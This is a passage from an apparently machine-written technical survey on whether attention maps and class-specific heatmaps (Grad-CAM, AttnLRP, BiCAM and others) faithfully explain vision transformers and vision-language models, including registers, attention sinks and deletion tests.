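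A bright spot in an attention map is not always a high-norm token. Baxevanakis and colleagues compared DINOv2-L's attention maps with maps of its token norms and found bright spots where the norm was not unusual. The two had been easy to confuse because the attention and norm maps look nearly identical in the larger DINOv2-G. The DINOv2-L comparison uses a few example images, and the model does have a small number of high-norm tokens, but a few counterexamples are enough to refute the claim that every bright spot is a high-norm token.

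High-norm tokens and tokens that receive heavy attention can plausibly be different tokens, because each layer rescales the tokens before it computes attention. A high-norm token therefore doesn't automatically get a large attention weight, and a token with an ordinary norm can get one if its key matches the query well. According to Baxevanakis and colleagues, it is still unclear why models develop either kind of outlier.

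### What the tokens store

In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) challenge the idea that high-norm patches store global information. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few learned features. The features from registers mostly matched objects and other high-level concepts, while those from high-norm patches matched backgrounds and textures. Removing the five most active features from the registers reduced the similarity between the model's original and altered representations by 48.17%, compared with only 0.31% for the high-norm patches.

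This is weak evidence against the original account because Varma and colleagues studied one layer of DINOv2-S, which has no real high-norm tokens according to the reassessment. Their "outliers" were the 2.37% of tokens with the largest norms. The large effect for registers is also weak evidence about what the registers store, since removing the five least active features had almost the same effect (47.05%). The model probably breaks down when its registers are disturbed too much. Replacing one register with its average value hardly mattered, but replacing two reduced the similarity by about half.

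These tokens also look almost the same for every image, which is another reason for doubt. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, measured an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images for the highest-norm register in DINOv2-G, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. But a few very large entries dominate this score, and the rescaling before the attention step shrinks them. The remaining entries can still differ between images, which would explain how a classifier can predict the image's class from such a token.

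### How to read a bright background patch

Suppose an attention map for a photograph of an aircraft highlights one patch of sky. The token at that position may contain very little about the sky but enough about the aircraft to identify its type. The class token would then be using information from that token, even though the pixels in the patch had almost no influence on the answer. Someone checking the model for spurious signals might wrongly conclude that it recognises aircraft by the sky.

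The model could also be relying on the sky, and the attention map would look the same. Plotting the norms of the patch tokens next to the map helps, because a very large norm at the bright spot suggests that the token there is storing information. A norm in the usual range doesn't rule out stored information, as DINOv2-L shows.

A bright patch may also have little effect on the answer, whatever it stores. *DEX-AR* (2026) shows examples where a vision-language model gave background tokens a lot of attention, but small changes to those tokens would barely have affected its next word, such as "cat" or "horse".

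### Is a cleaner map more faithful?

Jiang and colleagues tested how well attention maps match the outlines of objects in 4,276 photographs, which is a measure of plausibility. The untrained extra token raised the overlap from 34.7% to 40.0% for OpenCLIP, but only from 38.3% to 38.9% for DINOv2. A DINOv2 model with trained registers had less overlap than the plain one (33.9%), although it assigned more pixels correctly to object or background (91.4% against 87.6%). So even for plausibility, the advantage of the cleaner maps depends on the measure.

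Lappe and Giese ran a more direct test of faithfulness. If we leave out the class token's weight on itself, its attention output in the last layer is

o = Σ_patches α_j v_j + Σ_registers α_j v_j

where α_j is the weight on token j and v_j is that token's value vector. An attention map shows only the weights in the first sum. If the registers get 90% of the attention, the map displays the remaining 10%, and rescaling the colours makes it look like a complete map.

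In the small and base versions of DINOv2 with registers, most of the class token's attention went to patches. In the large and giant versions, more went to the registers, though the share in the giant model varied greatly from image to image. Lappe and Giese then blocked attention to the registers in the last layer and measured whether the resulting output placed the same images close together and the same images far apart as the full output did. For the two smaller models, the patches alone gave almost the same arrangement. The agreement broke down as the models got larger, and in the giant model the registers alone came closer to the full output than the patches did.

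Lappe and Giese also trained a classifier on the full output, using one image per class, and tested it on the output from patches alone. It did poorly for the two larger models. Part of this drop may occur because the patch-only vectors are unlike those the classifier was trained on, so the comparison of arrangements is better evidence. In one example, the giant model's attention map looked clean, but the patches' contribution was almost at right angles to the full output (a cosine similarity of −0.0092). They note that not every image shows a gap this large.

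These results mean that a clean last-layer map of a large model can omit most of the route by which the image affects the output. The object in the image may still be important to the model, because the registers got their information from the patches in earlier layers, and the test blocks attention only in the last layer.

Leaving out the registers doesn't solve this problem. In DINOv2-G without registers, the class token is already close to its final state before the last layer, and the residual connection contributes far more to the output than the patches do. The last layer makes only small corrections, and its attention map shows where those corrections come from. Lappe and Giese suggest building models without registers and without a class token in the earlier layers, but they did not train such a model, so its accuracy is unknown.

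### Current models

*DINOv3* (2025), which introduces the successor to DINOv2, uses four registers in all its main experiments. High-norm patches had returned in a version with 7 billion parameters, mostly in the background, and adding four registers removed them. An alternative, which adds a learned key and value to each attention step, left some of them in place. The registers made little difference to performance in this comparison. ImageNet accuracy rose from 86.4% to 86.6%, while a score for labelling every pixel fell from 53.2 to 53.0.

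DINOv3 also has a second kind of outlier that registers don't remove. A few entries in the patch vectors become extremely large in every patch of every image. Because all patches share them, they don't create bright spots in a norm map, but they can dominate a comparison between two patches. The developers recommend applying the model's final normalisation step, which shrinks these entries, before using its last-layer features.

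The DINOv3 experiments measured norms and task performance but not whether the attention maps are faithful, and Lappe and Giese tested only DINOv2. A clean map from DINOv3 could therefore also be unfaithful. Anyone who publishes one can at least report how much of the class token's attention went to the patches and how much to the registers, which requires no extra runs of the model.

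## Whether changing the attention changes the answer

If an attention map explains an answer, changing the attention weights should change the answer. Researchers can test this by altering only the weights and comparing the outputs. The image stays intact, which avoids the unnatural input created by greying out part of it. But the altered weights may be ones the model would never produce on its own, and researchers have disagreed since 2019 about what such a test proves.

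### The dispute in language processing

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested text models in which a recurrent network reads the words in order and an attention layer takes a weighted sum of its outputs. They shuffled the attention weights for each input and left the rest of the trained model unchanged. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but gave almost the same prediction. They often found such weights, so two very different attention maps could lead to nearly the same prediction.

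Attention can change without changing the answer when several words support the same answer. Suppose a film review contains "dull" and "boring", and their value vectors push the "negative" score up by 2.0 and 1.9. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total of 1.99, and swapping them gives 1.91. The map now highlights "boring" instead of "dull", but the model still rates the review as clearly negative. In a recurrent network, such swaps affect the score even less because the output at each word also contains information about the neighbouring words, much as patch tokens in late layers contain information about the rest of an object.

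In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that a second set of weights doesn't rule out the first as a valid explanation, since a prediction can have more than one. They also objected that searching for new weights separately for each input allows far more freedom than a trained model has. When they fixed all the weights to be equal, performance on some tasks hardly dropped, which means that attention had little to explain in those tasks. They also trained whole models to match the original predictions with attention as different as possible. A simple network that processes each word without its context performed better with the original weights than with the new ones.

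Jain and Wallace's result shows that an attention map isn't the only possible account of a prediction, but it doesn't show that the model's predictions don't depend on its attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter's result shows that learned weights contain information about which words matter for a task. Most people want a map to show whether the highlighted word in one particular review caused that review's label, and the result doesn't establish that.

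Both papers still influence work on images. *AnswerMap* (2026) cites Jain and Wallace as a reason to distrust attention maps. *NAS-PO* (2026), which trains models to rely more on the patches they attend to, cites both when it declines to claim a complete causal account of the model's reasoning.

### Visual attention sinks

A vision-language model feeds image tokens and the words of a question into a language model, which writes the answer. Its attention map usually shows how much weight the question's words, or the last word before the answer, give to each image token. In many models, a few image tokens, called visual attention sinks, get a large share of this weight whatever the question is.

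In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) studied attention sinks in ten models, using questions about small objects in large photographs. They counted an image token as a sink if it lay outside the box around the object the question was about and got at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention on the image were spread evenly. Qwen3-VL-8B had about four sinks per image in its most affected layer, and together they took 66% of the attention on the image.

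The sinks seem to come mostly from the language model. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B have the same vision encoder but different language models, and sinks receive 2% of the image attention in the first and 24% in the second. Language models also have a text sink, a token that absorbs attention regardless of its content, much as the separator token does in BERT. Zhang and colleagues found that an image token becomes a sink when its key vector points in the same direction as the text sink's, after subtracting the average image key. This similarity identified sinks almost perfectly in all seven models that had many of them. The length of the token's vector, which identifies high-norm patches in a vision encoder, identified sinks in only some model families.

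They then edited the keys in four of these models and showed that the key direction causes the sink. Removing the text sink's direction from the sinks' keys reduced the sinks' share of the image attention to zero, while removing a random direction had no effect. Giving the text sink's key to eight random image tokens made those tokens receive 91% to 97% of the image attention.

To find out whether the sinks matter for the answer, Zhang and colleagues used a gentler edit. If u is the text sink's key direction (a vector of length 1) and k is the key of a sink, the edit is

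k ← k − (k·u − m)u

where m is the median of k·u over all image tokens. The sink's key then looks ordinary along this one direction, and its value vector stays the same. In the same four models, accuracy changed by at most three percentage points and the probabilities for the first word of the answer barely moved. The attention map changed completely. Before the edit, the most-attended image token was never on the object in question, and afterwards it was there in 16% to 72% of images, depending on the model.

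The freed attention went back to the text sink. The object gained none, and it ranked first only because the sinks no longer outranked it. The change preserved the answers because the sinks' value vectors are small. In the most affected layers, the sinks held 29% to 77% of the image attention but supplied only 3% to 16% of the length of the attention step's output.

The Gemma-4 models are an exception. Most of their layers can attend only to nearby tokens, and the question is too far from the text sink to attend to it, so image tokens act as sinks instead. These sinks have value vectors of ordinary size, and editing their keys changed the output much more but did not clean up the map. Whether a bright spot that looks like a harmless sink affects the output can therefore depend on the model family.

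Zhang and colleagues found that the cleaned map is much better than the raw map at finding the relevant object. When they used Qwen3-VL-8B's map to choose a region to enlarge, the raw map missed the object in 78% of cases and the cleaned map in 10%. This evidence doesn't establish their broader claim that the cleaned map once again records where the model looks, nor does it show whether the answer depends on the attention that remains. When they forced the freed attention onto the image instead of letting it return to the text sink, attention to the object rose by up to 2.6 times, but accuracy stayed the same.

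### Interventions that do change answers

Other interventions have a clear effect. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) identifies a small set of heads that direct attention to the object named in a request. In its examples, masking these heads removes the attention on the object, and the model draws the object's box in the wrong place. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) removed the 10 and then the 50 heads that contributed most to processing the image. Captions got worse, and the model more often named a common kind of object instead of the one in the picture. However, removing a head removes the information it carries as well as its attention weights, so these experiments are good evidence that the heads matter but weaker evidence about the pattern of their weights.

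*Encoded but Unused* (2026) changes only the attention weights, raising attention to the relevant object in every layer and head. In some cases, this corrects a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues found no gain in accuracy from a similar change, but the two results are compatible because extra attention can correct some answers and spoil others. *Encoded but Unused* also measures how often the change makes a correct answer wrong.

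*Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) reports that vision-language models often attend to the right evidence in their deep layers and still answer wrongly. In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of only 0.001 between how concentrated the attention was and whether the answer was correct, across 3,090 cases from three model families. Yet hiding the 30% of patches that received the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 to 11.3 percentage points, so the model does need to attend to an object to read it.

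How much a model's answer depends on attention can also differ between models with the same architecture. *NAS-PO* removed the 15% of patches with the most attention and, separately, the 15% with the least, and compared how often the answer changed. The difference was 0.31 after the paper's own training method and 0.13 after a standard one. The result of an intervention on one model is therefore weak evidence about another, even one with the same architecture.

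### Transplanting attention between steps

Some recent models produce a series of internal vectors, called latent tokens, before they answer. These are supposed to work like a visual sketchpad, but Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) doubted in *Beyond Visual Memory* that they store a usable picture. When the researchers replaced the vectors with zeros, noise or fixed vectors, average accuracy changed by at most 2.7 percentage points in the six models they tested. But in four of the six, attention to the image was much more concentrated while the model produced the latent tokens than while it wrote the answer. Any benefit from latent tokens might therefore come from which parts of the image the model attends to while producing them.

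To test this, Guo and colleagues took questions about small objects that a model answered correctly with latent tokens and wrongly without them. They ran the model without latent tokens and changed its attention to the image while it wrote the answer, only in the layers where the difference in concentration had been largest. The total attention on the image stayed the same, so the intervention changed only how the model distributed it. There were three versions:

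- the model's own attention from its latent steps
- attention that was just as concentrated, but on random places
- attention on the object in question

The table shows how many of the lost answers each version recovered, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. MVH is the researchers' method, and ILVR is an earlier method they retrained.

| Model | Cases | Own latent-step attention | Random places | Correct object |
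|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVH, supervised training | 45 | 47% (33–62) | 42% (28–56) | 60% (46–73) |
| MVH, after reinforcement learning | 18 | 39% (17–61) | 33% (13–56) | 56% (33–78) |
| ILVR, first stage | 78 | 36% (26–47) | 33% (23–44) | 49% (38–60) |

The model's own attention did better than attention on random places by only 3 to 6 percentage points, or about one or two cases per model, and all three confidence intervals for the difference include zero. The first column is therefore not strong evidence that the model finds the right places during its latent steps, though the samples are too small to rule out a real advantage. Attention on the correct object did better than both, so location probably matters, but its confidence intervals also overlap with those for random places.

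Guo and colleagues also chose cases that make the recovery rates look better than they are. The model got every one of these questions wrong without latent tokens, so changing its attention could only help. If a disturbance pushed the model to a different option at random, the model would be right a third of the time on a question with four options. The recovery rate of 33% to 42% for random places is close to that, although a disturbance would probably leave many answers unchanged. Testing the same changes on questions the model already answered correctly would show how many right answers they make wrong.

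This experiment supports the claim that the distribution of attention over the image can change the answer, but not the stronger claim that the model's own latent-step attention is valuable because of where in the image it falls.

### AnswerMap

*AnswerMap* does not use the attention weights. It cuts the image into eight horizontal and eight vertical strips, shows the model each strip on its own and asks whether the thing in question is there. A strip's score is the model's probability of "yes". Each cell in the 8 by 8 map gets the score of its row times the score of its column. If a row scores 0.9 and a column 0.8, the cell where they cross gets 0.72. The map takes 16 runs of the model and needs only the output probabilities, so it also works for models whose internals are secret.

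The paper tests its maps in two ways. In the first, the model points to the object by choosing a cell, and the score is the chance that the map ranks that cell above a random one (0.5 for a map with no information). On one set of photographs, Qwen3-VL-4B's AnswerMap scored 0.82, while attention scored 0.38 even in its best layer. A blank image gave exactly 0.5, so the wording of the question alone doesn't produce the result.

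The second test greys out the eight highest-scoring cells and counts how many correct answers change. For questions about text in photographs, greying out AnswerMap's cells changed 53.4% of correct answers, compared with 18.8% for attention's cells and 8.2% for random cells. Attention did more than twice as well as chance on these questions, so *AnswerMap*'s conclusion that attention fails both tests is too strong for them. On a second set of questions, about objects and their relations, attention did no better than chance (3.0% against 4.5%). Attention also beat chance on the first test in a larger model, Qwen3-VL-8B, with a score of 0.63.

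Attention sinks probably account for much of attention's poor performance, as the paper suggests. Its comparison used raw attention maps. In Qwen3-VL-4B, Zhang and colleagues' edit increased the share of images where the most-attended token was on the object from 0% to 41%. A fairer test of attention as an explanation would include the edited maps.

If the object appears in the top left and the bottom right, AnswerMap also marks the top right and the bottom left, because those cells lie in a matching row and a matching column. A more fundamental limitation is that AnswerMap shows where the model can recognise something when given only a strip of the image, which may differ from what the model used when given the whole image. The deletion test addresses this problem, but on that test AnswerMap was only slightly better than hiding one cell at a time and measuring the effect (53.4% against 48.8%,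 and less than one percentage point apart in the three other models).

The paper also reports that the model got 42 of 500 questions wrong, and that adding an enlarged crop of the map's main region corrected half of those answers. A random crop corrected 38% of them but lowered overall accuracy from 91.6% to 89.0%. As in the transplant experiment, counting only the answers that were wrong to begin with can make almost any change look useful.

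### Why a null result may reflect redundancy

A model could correctly report the speed limit from a photograph with two identical speed-limit signs, and its attention map could highlight both. Blocking attention to either sign alone would not change the answer, because the model could still read the other. Someone who tested the signs one at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though blocking both would make the model answer incorrectly.

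According to *AnswerMap*, *Visual Attention Faithfulness in Vision-Language Models Is Heterogeneous* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the faithfulness of attention varies from input to input, and that often no single attended region is necessary for the answer. A model's average faithfulness can therefore hide the fact that its attention map is faithful for some images and not for others.

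The second copy of the information can be in the model's other tokens. If the number on the sign was copied into the question's tokens in an early layer, blocking attention to the sign in a later layer will have little effect. Other image tokens may also contain a copy, as registers do in some vision encoders.

Changing what a model uses may not change its answer if the model can get the same information elsewhere. Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) show this in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*. They changed latent tokens, not attention weights, in a model whose latent tokens describe a crop of the image. The model was right 79% of the time with the correct latent tokens and 78% to 80% with uninformative ones. Then they trained and tested a version with the relevant region hidden in the image, so that only the latent tokens contained it. Accuracy was 75% with the correct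 tokens and 59% to 61% with uninformative ones. The first model didn't need its latent tokens because it could get the same information from the image, but a model of the same design could learn to use them when the image lacked that information.

If an answer stays the same when researchers change the attention weights, the original weights were not necessary for that answer. The highlighted region may still have been relevant, and the model may still do worse if it can't attend to any of the evidence. To rule out either possibility, researchers would have to block all the likely sources of evidence together, in every layer where the model could get information from them. If the answer does change, the altered weights matter for that input. Showing that the highlighted region in particular matters requires a comparison with equally concentrated attention elsewhere.

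## Maps tied to a particular class

Rollout gives the same map for every class, as Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) point out in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*. So does any other method that uses only attention weights, because the model computes the weights before the classifier produces any scores.

Class-specific methods start from the score of one class and work backwards, usually with gradients. The gradient of a score with respect to a number inside the network is the rate at which the score changes when that number changes slightly. One backward pass gives the gradients for all the internal numbers. The scores for "dog" and "cat", for example, have different gradients, so heatmaps computed from them can differ.

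### Grad-CAM

The best-known class-specific method comes from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, who designed it for convolutional networks. The last convolutional layer of such a network produces many grids of features, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Let F^k_ij be the value of feature k at row i and column j, and y^c the score for class c before the softmax. Grad-CAM gives each feature a single weight, its average gradient over all Z positions in the grid:

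w_k^c = (1/Z) Σ_ij ∂y^c/∂F^k_ij

It then adds up the weighted features at each position and replaces negative totals with zero:

M^c_ij = max(0, Σ_k w_k^c F^k_ij)

Suppose a fur feature has a value of 3 at some position and a whisker feature has a value of 2. If their weights for "dog" are 1 and −0.5, the "dog" map shows 3 − 1 = 2 there. If their weights for "cat" are 0.2 and 2, the "cat" map shows 0.6 + 4 = 4.6. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative totals because those positions probably belong to other classes. When they kept the negative totals, the maps sometimes covered more than the requested object.

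The maps were tested by drawing a box around the largest bright region. With a standard network, the class and the box were both right for 43.5% of ImageNet photographs. The network named the right class for 69.6% of the photographs, and the box was right in about 62% of those cases. Maps made from pixel gradients did worse, with both class and box right for 38.9%. This test measures how well a map locates an object, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

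### Gradient-weighted attention

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, apply gradients to the attention weights instead. For each layer they compute

Ā = mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

where A is a head's attention matrix and ∇A contains the gradient of the class score with respect to each attention weight. The symbol ⊙ means that each weight is multiplied by its own gradient, and the plus sign means that negative products become zero. Starting with R = I, the method updates R ← R + ĀR from the first layer to the last, and the class token's row of the final R is the map. This is very similar to rollout, except that the gradients now determine how much each head and each weight counts.

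In the earlier example, two heads split their weight between a bird's beak and the sky, 0.9 to 0.1 in the first head and 0.1 to 0.9 in the second. Suppose the gradients for "bird" at the beak and the sky are 2 and 0.5 in the first head, and 0.1 and −1 in the second. The products of weight and gradient are then 1.8 and 0.05 in the first head, and 0.01 and −0.9 in the second. The method sets the negative product to zero and averages over the heads, which gives 0.905 for the beak and 0.025 for the sky, instead of the 0.5 for both that comes from averaging the weights alone.

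The gradients also depend on the value vectors, which plain attention maps leave out. The gradient with respect to the attention weight on token j is g · v_j, where g is the gradient with respect to the head's output and v_j is the token's value vector. A token with a tiny value vector therefore gets a tiny gradient, even if its attention weight is large.

The 2021 method also works for models with separate image and text inputs, and for object detectors, where each detected object gets its own map. But it removes negative products, so a patch that counts strongly against "bird" looks the same as one that makes no difference.

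### AttnLRP

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the class score among the units of the previous layer, then divides each unit's share among the units of the layer before that, and so on back to the image. The shares, called relevances, should add up to the same total in every layer. If the "dog" score is 8, the relevances of the patches should also sum to 8. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) cites this constant total as an advantage over gradients, which can shrink or explode as they pass through many layers.

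Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, adapt the idea to transformers. Their general rule says that a unit with output f_j and relevance R_j passes this amount back to its input x_i:

R_(i←j) = x_i (∂f_j/∂x_i) R_j / f_j

Attention needs special treatment because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the image. If o = Σ_j α_j v_j is one entry of a head's output, the rule assigns a fraction α_j v_j / o of the relevance to the weight α_j and the same fraction to the value v_j. This would double the total relevance, so AttnLRP halves both shares.

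In the earlier example, two patches have weights of 0.6 and 0.3 and values of 0.1 and 2. If the values are single numbers, the patches contribute about 9% and 91% of the output. If the output has a relevance of 1, the second patch's weight and value each get about 0.455, and the first patch's each get about 0.045. The values' relevance goes directly back to the patch tokens, while the weights' relevance has to pass through the softmax first.

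For the softmax, let z_j be the score that becomes the weight α_j. The general rule then gives

R(z_j) = z_j [R(α_j) − α_j Σ_m R(α_m)]

A positive score therefore gets positive relevance only if its share of the relevance is larger than its share of the attention. The first patch has 60% of the attention but only 9% of the relevance, so its score gets negative relevance. This makes sense because less attention to that patch would leave more for the second patch and increase the output. AttnLRP then passes the relevance of the scores on to the queries and keys.

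In practice, the total is not exactly preserved, because part of the relevance can go to a constant term, which doesn't pass it further back. Preserving the total also doesn't guarantee sensible shares. In a residual connection that adds 101 and −100, an output relevance of 1 splits into shares of 101 and −100. These still sum to 1 but make both inputs look extremely important. Chefer and colleagues' 2020 method, which combined gradients with relevance, rescaled the shares to avoid this problem.

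Achtibat and colleagues report that AttnLRP is more faithful than earlier methods, including ones that repeatedly alter the input, and that it reduces the noise in maps for vision transformers. They also criticise rollout-based maps for their checkerboard patterns. But Ayyar and colleagues found a checkerboard pattern in AttnLRP's own maps, so its visual advantage probably depends on the model and the images.

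### Filtering the attention

Ayyar and colleagues' own method, RFEM, is meant to remove the noise by filtering the attention. It applies rollout to each head number separately, so the third head of one layer is combined only with the third head of the next. It then computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the entries in each resulting matrix. Entries of at least μ + Kσ become 1 and the rest become 0, where the user chooses K. The final map is the sum of the filtered matrices, each multiplied by its largest original entry. The class-specific version, RFEM-Class, first multiplies the attention weights by their gradients.

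There is no obvious reason to link heads by number, because each layer mixes the outputs of all its heads before the next layer begins. The filter also discards differences in strength. If the threshold is 0.009, entries of 0.010 and 0.200 in the same head both become 1.

The method still does well in tests. Ayyar and colleagues removed regions from 5,000 ImageNet photographs, starting with either the most or the least important, and compared the effects. Higher scores are better. RFEM-Class scored 8.33 and AttnLRP 8.69, while a fixed spot in the centre of every image scored 1.26. RFEM-Class was faster than AttnLRP, taking 0.03 seconds per image instead of 0.09.

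The version of RFEM without gradients scored 8.05 on the same photographs, so making the map class-specific added little. This is probably because most ImageNet photographs have one main object, and a map of that object matches the predicted class anyway. On photographs with several objects, the score was 0.075 without gradients and 0.30 with them.

### Keeping the evidence against a class

*What Helps—and What Hurts* (Su and Luo, 2026) introduces BiCAM, which keeps the negative values. For each head, it multiplies the class token's attention weight on a patch by g · v_j, the same gradient as before, and sums the results over the heads and the last eight of 12 layers. In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the map for "tusker" marks the elephant as evidence for the class and the zebra as evidence against it, while the map for "zebra" does the reverse.

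To test faithfulness, Su and Luo replaced the 196 patches of each image with zeros one at a time and tracked the model's accuracy. If a map is faithful, accuracy should fall quickly when the most important patches are removed first and slowly when the least important are removed first. They tested both orders. The score is the area under the accuracy curve for least-important-first minus the area for most-important-first, which is the difference in average accuracy between the two orders. A random ranking would score about 0. On ImageNet, BiCAM scored 0.5478 − 0.1654 = 0.3824.

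| Method | ImageNet | VOC, two classes | COCO, two classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.269 | 0.148 | 0.181 |
| Earlier LRP-based method | 0.340 | 0.403 | 0.398 |
| AGCAM | 0.369 | 0.427 | 0.414 |
| BiCAM | 0.382 | 0.463 | 0.441 |

Rollout falls much further behind on the VOC and COCO images, which contain objects of two classes. This is good evidence that class-specific maps are most useful when an image contains more than one class.

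The evidence that negative values help is weaker. AGCAM also combines attention with gradients but keeps only positive evidence, and on ImageNet it scores only 0.013 less than BiCAM. AGCAM was slightly better when the most important patches were removed first, with an average accuracy of 0.161 against BiCAM's 0.165 (lower is better). BiCAM's advantage on ImageNet comes entirely from the test that removes the least important patches first. Negative values plausibly help in that test, because patches that count against the class then rank below irrelevant ones. Su and Luo did not compare BiCAM with AttnLRP.

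BiCAM also softens the attention weights before using them, with a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's own weights unchanged, the maps matched the outlines of objects poorly (an overlap of 0.105, where 1 is perfect). Su and Luo chose a temperature of 2, which gave the most plausible maps, with an overlap of 0.370, but a temperature of 3 gave more faithful maps on the same images (a faithfulness score of 0.490 against 0.463).

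A negative value likewise means only that a tiny increase in that patch's contribution would lower the class score. Su and Luo caution that it doesn't show what would happen if the patch were absent.

### The husky and the flute

Starting from a class score doesn't guarantee that two classes get different maps. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows two heatmaps of a dog, which the figure loosely calls attention maps. One shows the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", yet they look essentially the same. Someone who saw only the husky map might find it convincing, but a model that is always wrong could have equally convincing maps, so Rudin criticises showing maps only for the correct label.

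Maps for different classes may look alike because of the method used to make them. Guided backpropagation, for example, uses altered gradients to show fine detail such as a cat's stripes. Selvaraju and colleagues found that its pictures for "cat" and "dog" were nearly identical for a photograph of both animals, whereas Grad-CAM separated the two. In 2020, Chefer and colleagues criticized several other gradient methods for the same problem. These methods tend to highlight whatever stands out in the image.

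The other possible cause is the model itself, since the dog's face could raise the "husky" score a lot and the "flute" score a little. If the highest value is 5 on one map and 0.02 on the other, rescaling each map to its own maximum makes them look equally strong. Both maps would then be faithful, and drawing them on a shared colour scale would reveal the difference. Rudin's example is a single image, so it doesn't show how common either cause is.

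### Regions the network cannot use

Grad-CAM can also highlight parts of an image that have no effect on the output, because it gives each feature the same weight everywhere. Suppose a feature has a value of 4 at both the top and bottom of an image, but the rest of the network uses only the top. The gradient might be 2 at the top and 0 at the bottom. Grad-CAM multiplies the feature by the average gradient, 1, so it shows 4 in both places. HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies each value by its own gradient, shows 8 at the top and 0 at the bottom.

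*CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2025) analyzes a simple convolutional network whose classifier ignores the lower half of the feature grid. It proves that if the network has more than 20 filters and random starting weights, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the image is not completely black, including in the ignored half. The proof covers only untrained networks.

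The researchers therefore trained a larger network on ImageNet and permanently set some of its weights to zero, so that the bottom 24% of the image could not affect the output. The network still classified 66.5% of photographs correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same design without the restriction. They then made test images with two objects of the same class, one in the visible part and one in the blind part.

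They treated the heatmap's values as a vector and measured its length within the blind part as a percentage of its length over the whole image. The correct score is zero, which only HiResCAM achieved out of eight methods. Grad-CAM scored 22.7% on one set of images and 21.6% on the other. A uniform heatmap would score about 49%, so Grad-CAM did favour the visible part. EigenCAM, at 51.7% and 55.8%, did slightly worse than a uniform heatmap would.

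How far this applies to other models depends on their design. Some convolutional networks average each feature over all positions just before the classifier. Each feature's gradient is then the same at every position, so Grad-CAM's single weight is exact for the last layer. In a vision transformer, the class token takes different amounts from different patches, so averaging the gradient could cause errors there too, although Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested only convolutional networks.

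### Objects that are not in the image

CLIP and the similar model SigLIP turn an image and a piece of text into one vector each and score the match by the angle between them. A user can therefore request a map for any word, even the name of an object that isn't in the image. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues, 2026) found that in that case the map often highlights another object, such as a dog when the word is "cat".

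They explain this with the text vectors. Let a and b be the vectors for "dog" and "cat", both of length 1, and θ the angle between them. Then

b = cos θ · a + b⊥

where b⊥ is the part of b at right angles to a. If a map depends linearly on the text vector, the "cat" map equals cos θ times the "dog" map plus a map for b⊥. Across all pairs of ImageNet class names, the average value of cos θ was 0.59, so a typical map would contain a large share of the map for any other class. The argument is only approximate for methods that remove negative values, since these are not linear, and the map for b⊥ could also cancel some of the shared part.

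Bilgiç and colleagues propose removing the parts of the text vector shared with related words before computing the map. The table shows the overlap, in percent, between the maps and the object in the image when the word named that object and when it named something absent. A good method should score high in the first case and low in the second.

| Method and model | Present | Absent | Present, after the fix | Absent, after the fix |
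|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention, CLIP | 48.7 | 44.9 | 51.3 | 43.0 |
| Gradient-weighted attention, SigLIP | 37.7 | 36.7 | 39.6 | 38.5 |
| Grad-CAM, CLIP | 44.7 | 33.8 | 51.4 | 34.2 |
| Grad-CAM, SigLIP | 38.7 | 34.8 | 43.3 | 37.2 |

With gradient-weighted attention, the maps for absent objects overlapped with the wrong object almost as much as the correct maps did. The fix mostly improved the maps for objects that were present. The overlap for absent objects stayed at about 40%, averaged over all nine combinations of method and model.

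Some of the maps that Bilgiç and colleagues call hallucinations may be faithful. If CLIP gives a picture of a dog a fairly high score for "cat" because dogs and cats are similar, the dog is the reason for that score. The fix replaces the text vector, so the new map explains a score that the model didn't use. In a study with 200 participants, the changed maps made it easier to identify the class and increased people's trust, but neither result shows that the maps are more faithful.

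### A place without a property

A class-specific map can show that a dog's face matters for "husky" and not for "cat", but like an attention map, it doesn't show which property of the face the model uses. Grad-CAM loses this information when it adds up the features' contributions at each position. A value of 2 could come from a fur feature that contributes 3 and a whisker feature that contributes −1, or from an ear feature alone.

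AttnLRP can keep some of this information because it also computes a relevance for each unit inside the network. Achtibat and colleagues used these relevances to find a unit that contributed to the word "Arctic" in a language model's output. When they switched it off and activated other units, the output changed to "Desert" or "Candy Store". But someone must work out what a unit represents before its relevance can show which property the model used.

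## Testing a map by removing parts of the image

Most of the faithfulness scores so far come from experiments that remove parts of an image and run the model again. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed the two most common versions, deletion and insertion, in *RISE*.

A deletion test starts with the whole image and removes regions from most to least important according to the heatmap. After each step, it records the model's confidence in the class. If the map is faithful, the confidence should fall quickly. The score is the area under the curve that plots confidence against the share of the image removed, so a lower score is better.

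Suppose the confidence is 0.9 for the whole image and falls to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 as each third of the image disappears. The area under each segment is its width times the average of its two ends, so the total is

⅓ × (0.65 + 0.30 + 0.15) ≈ 0.37

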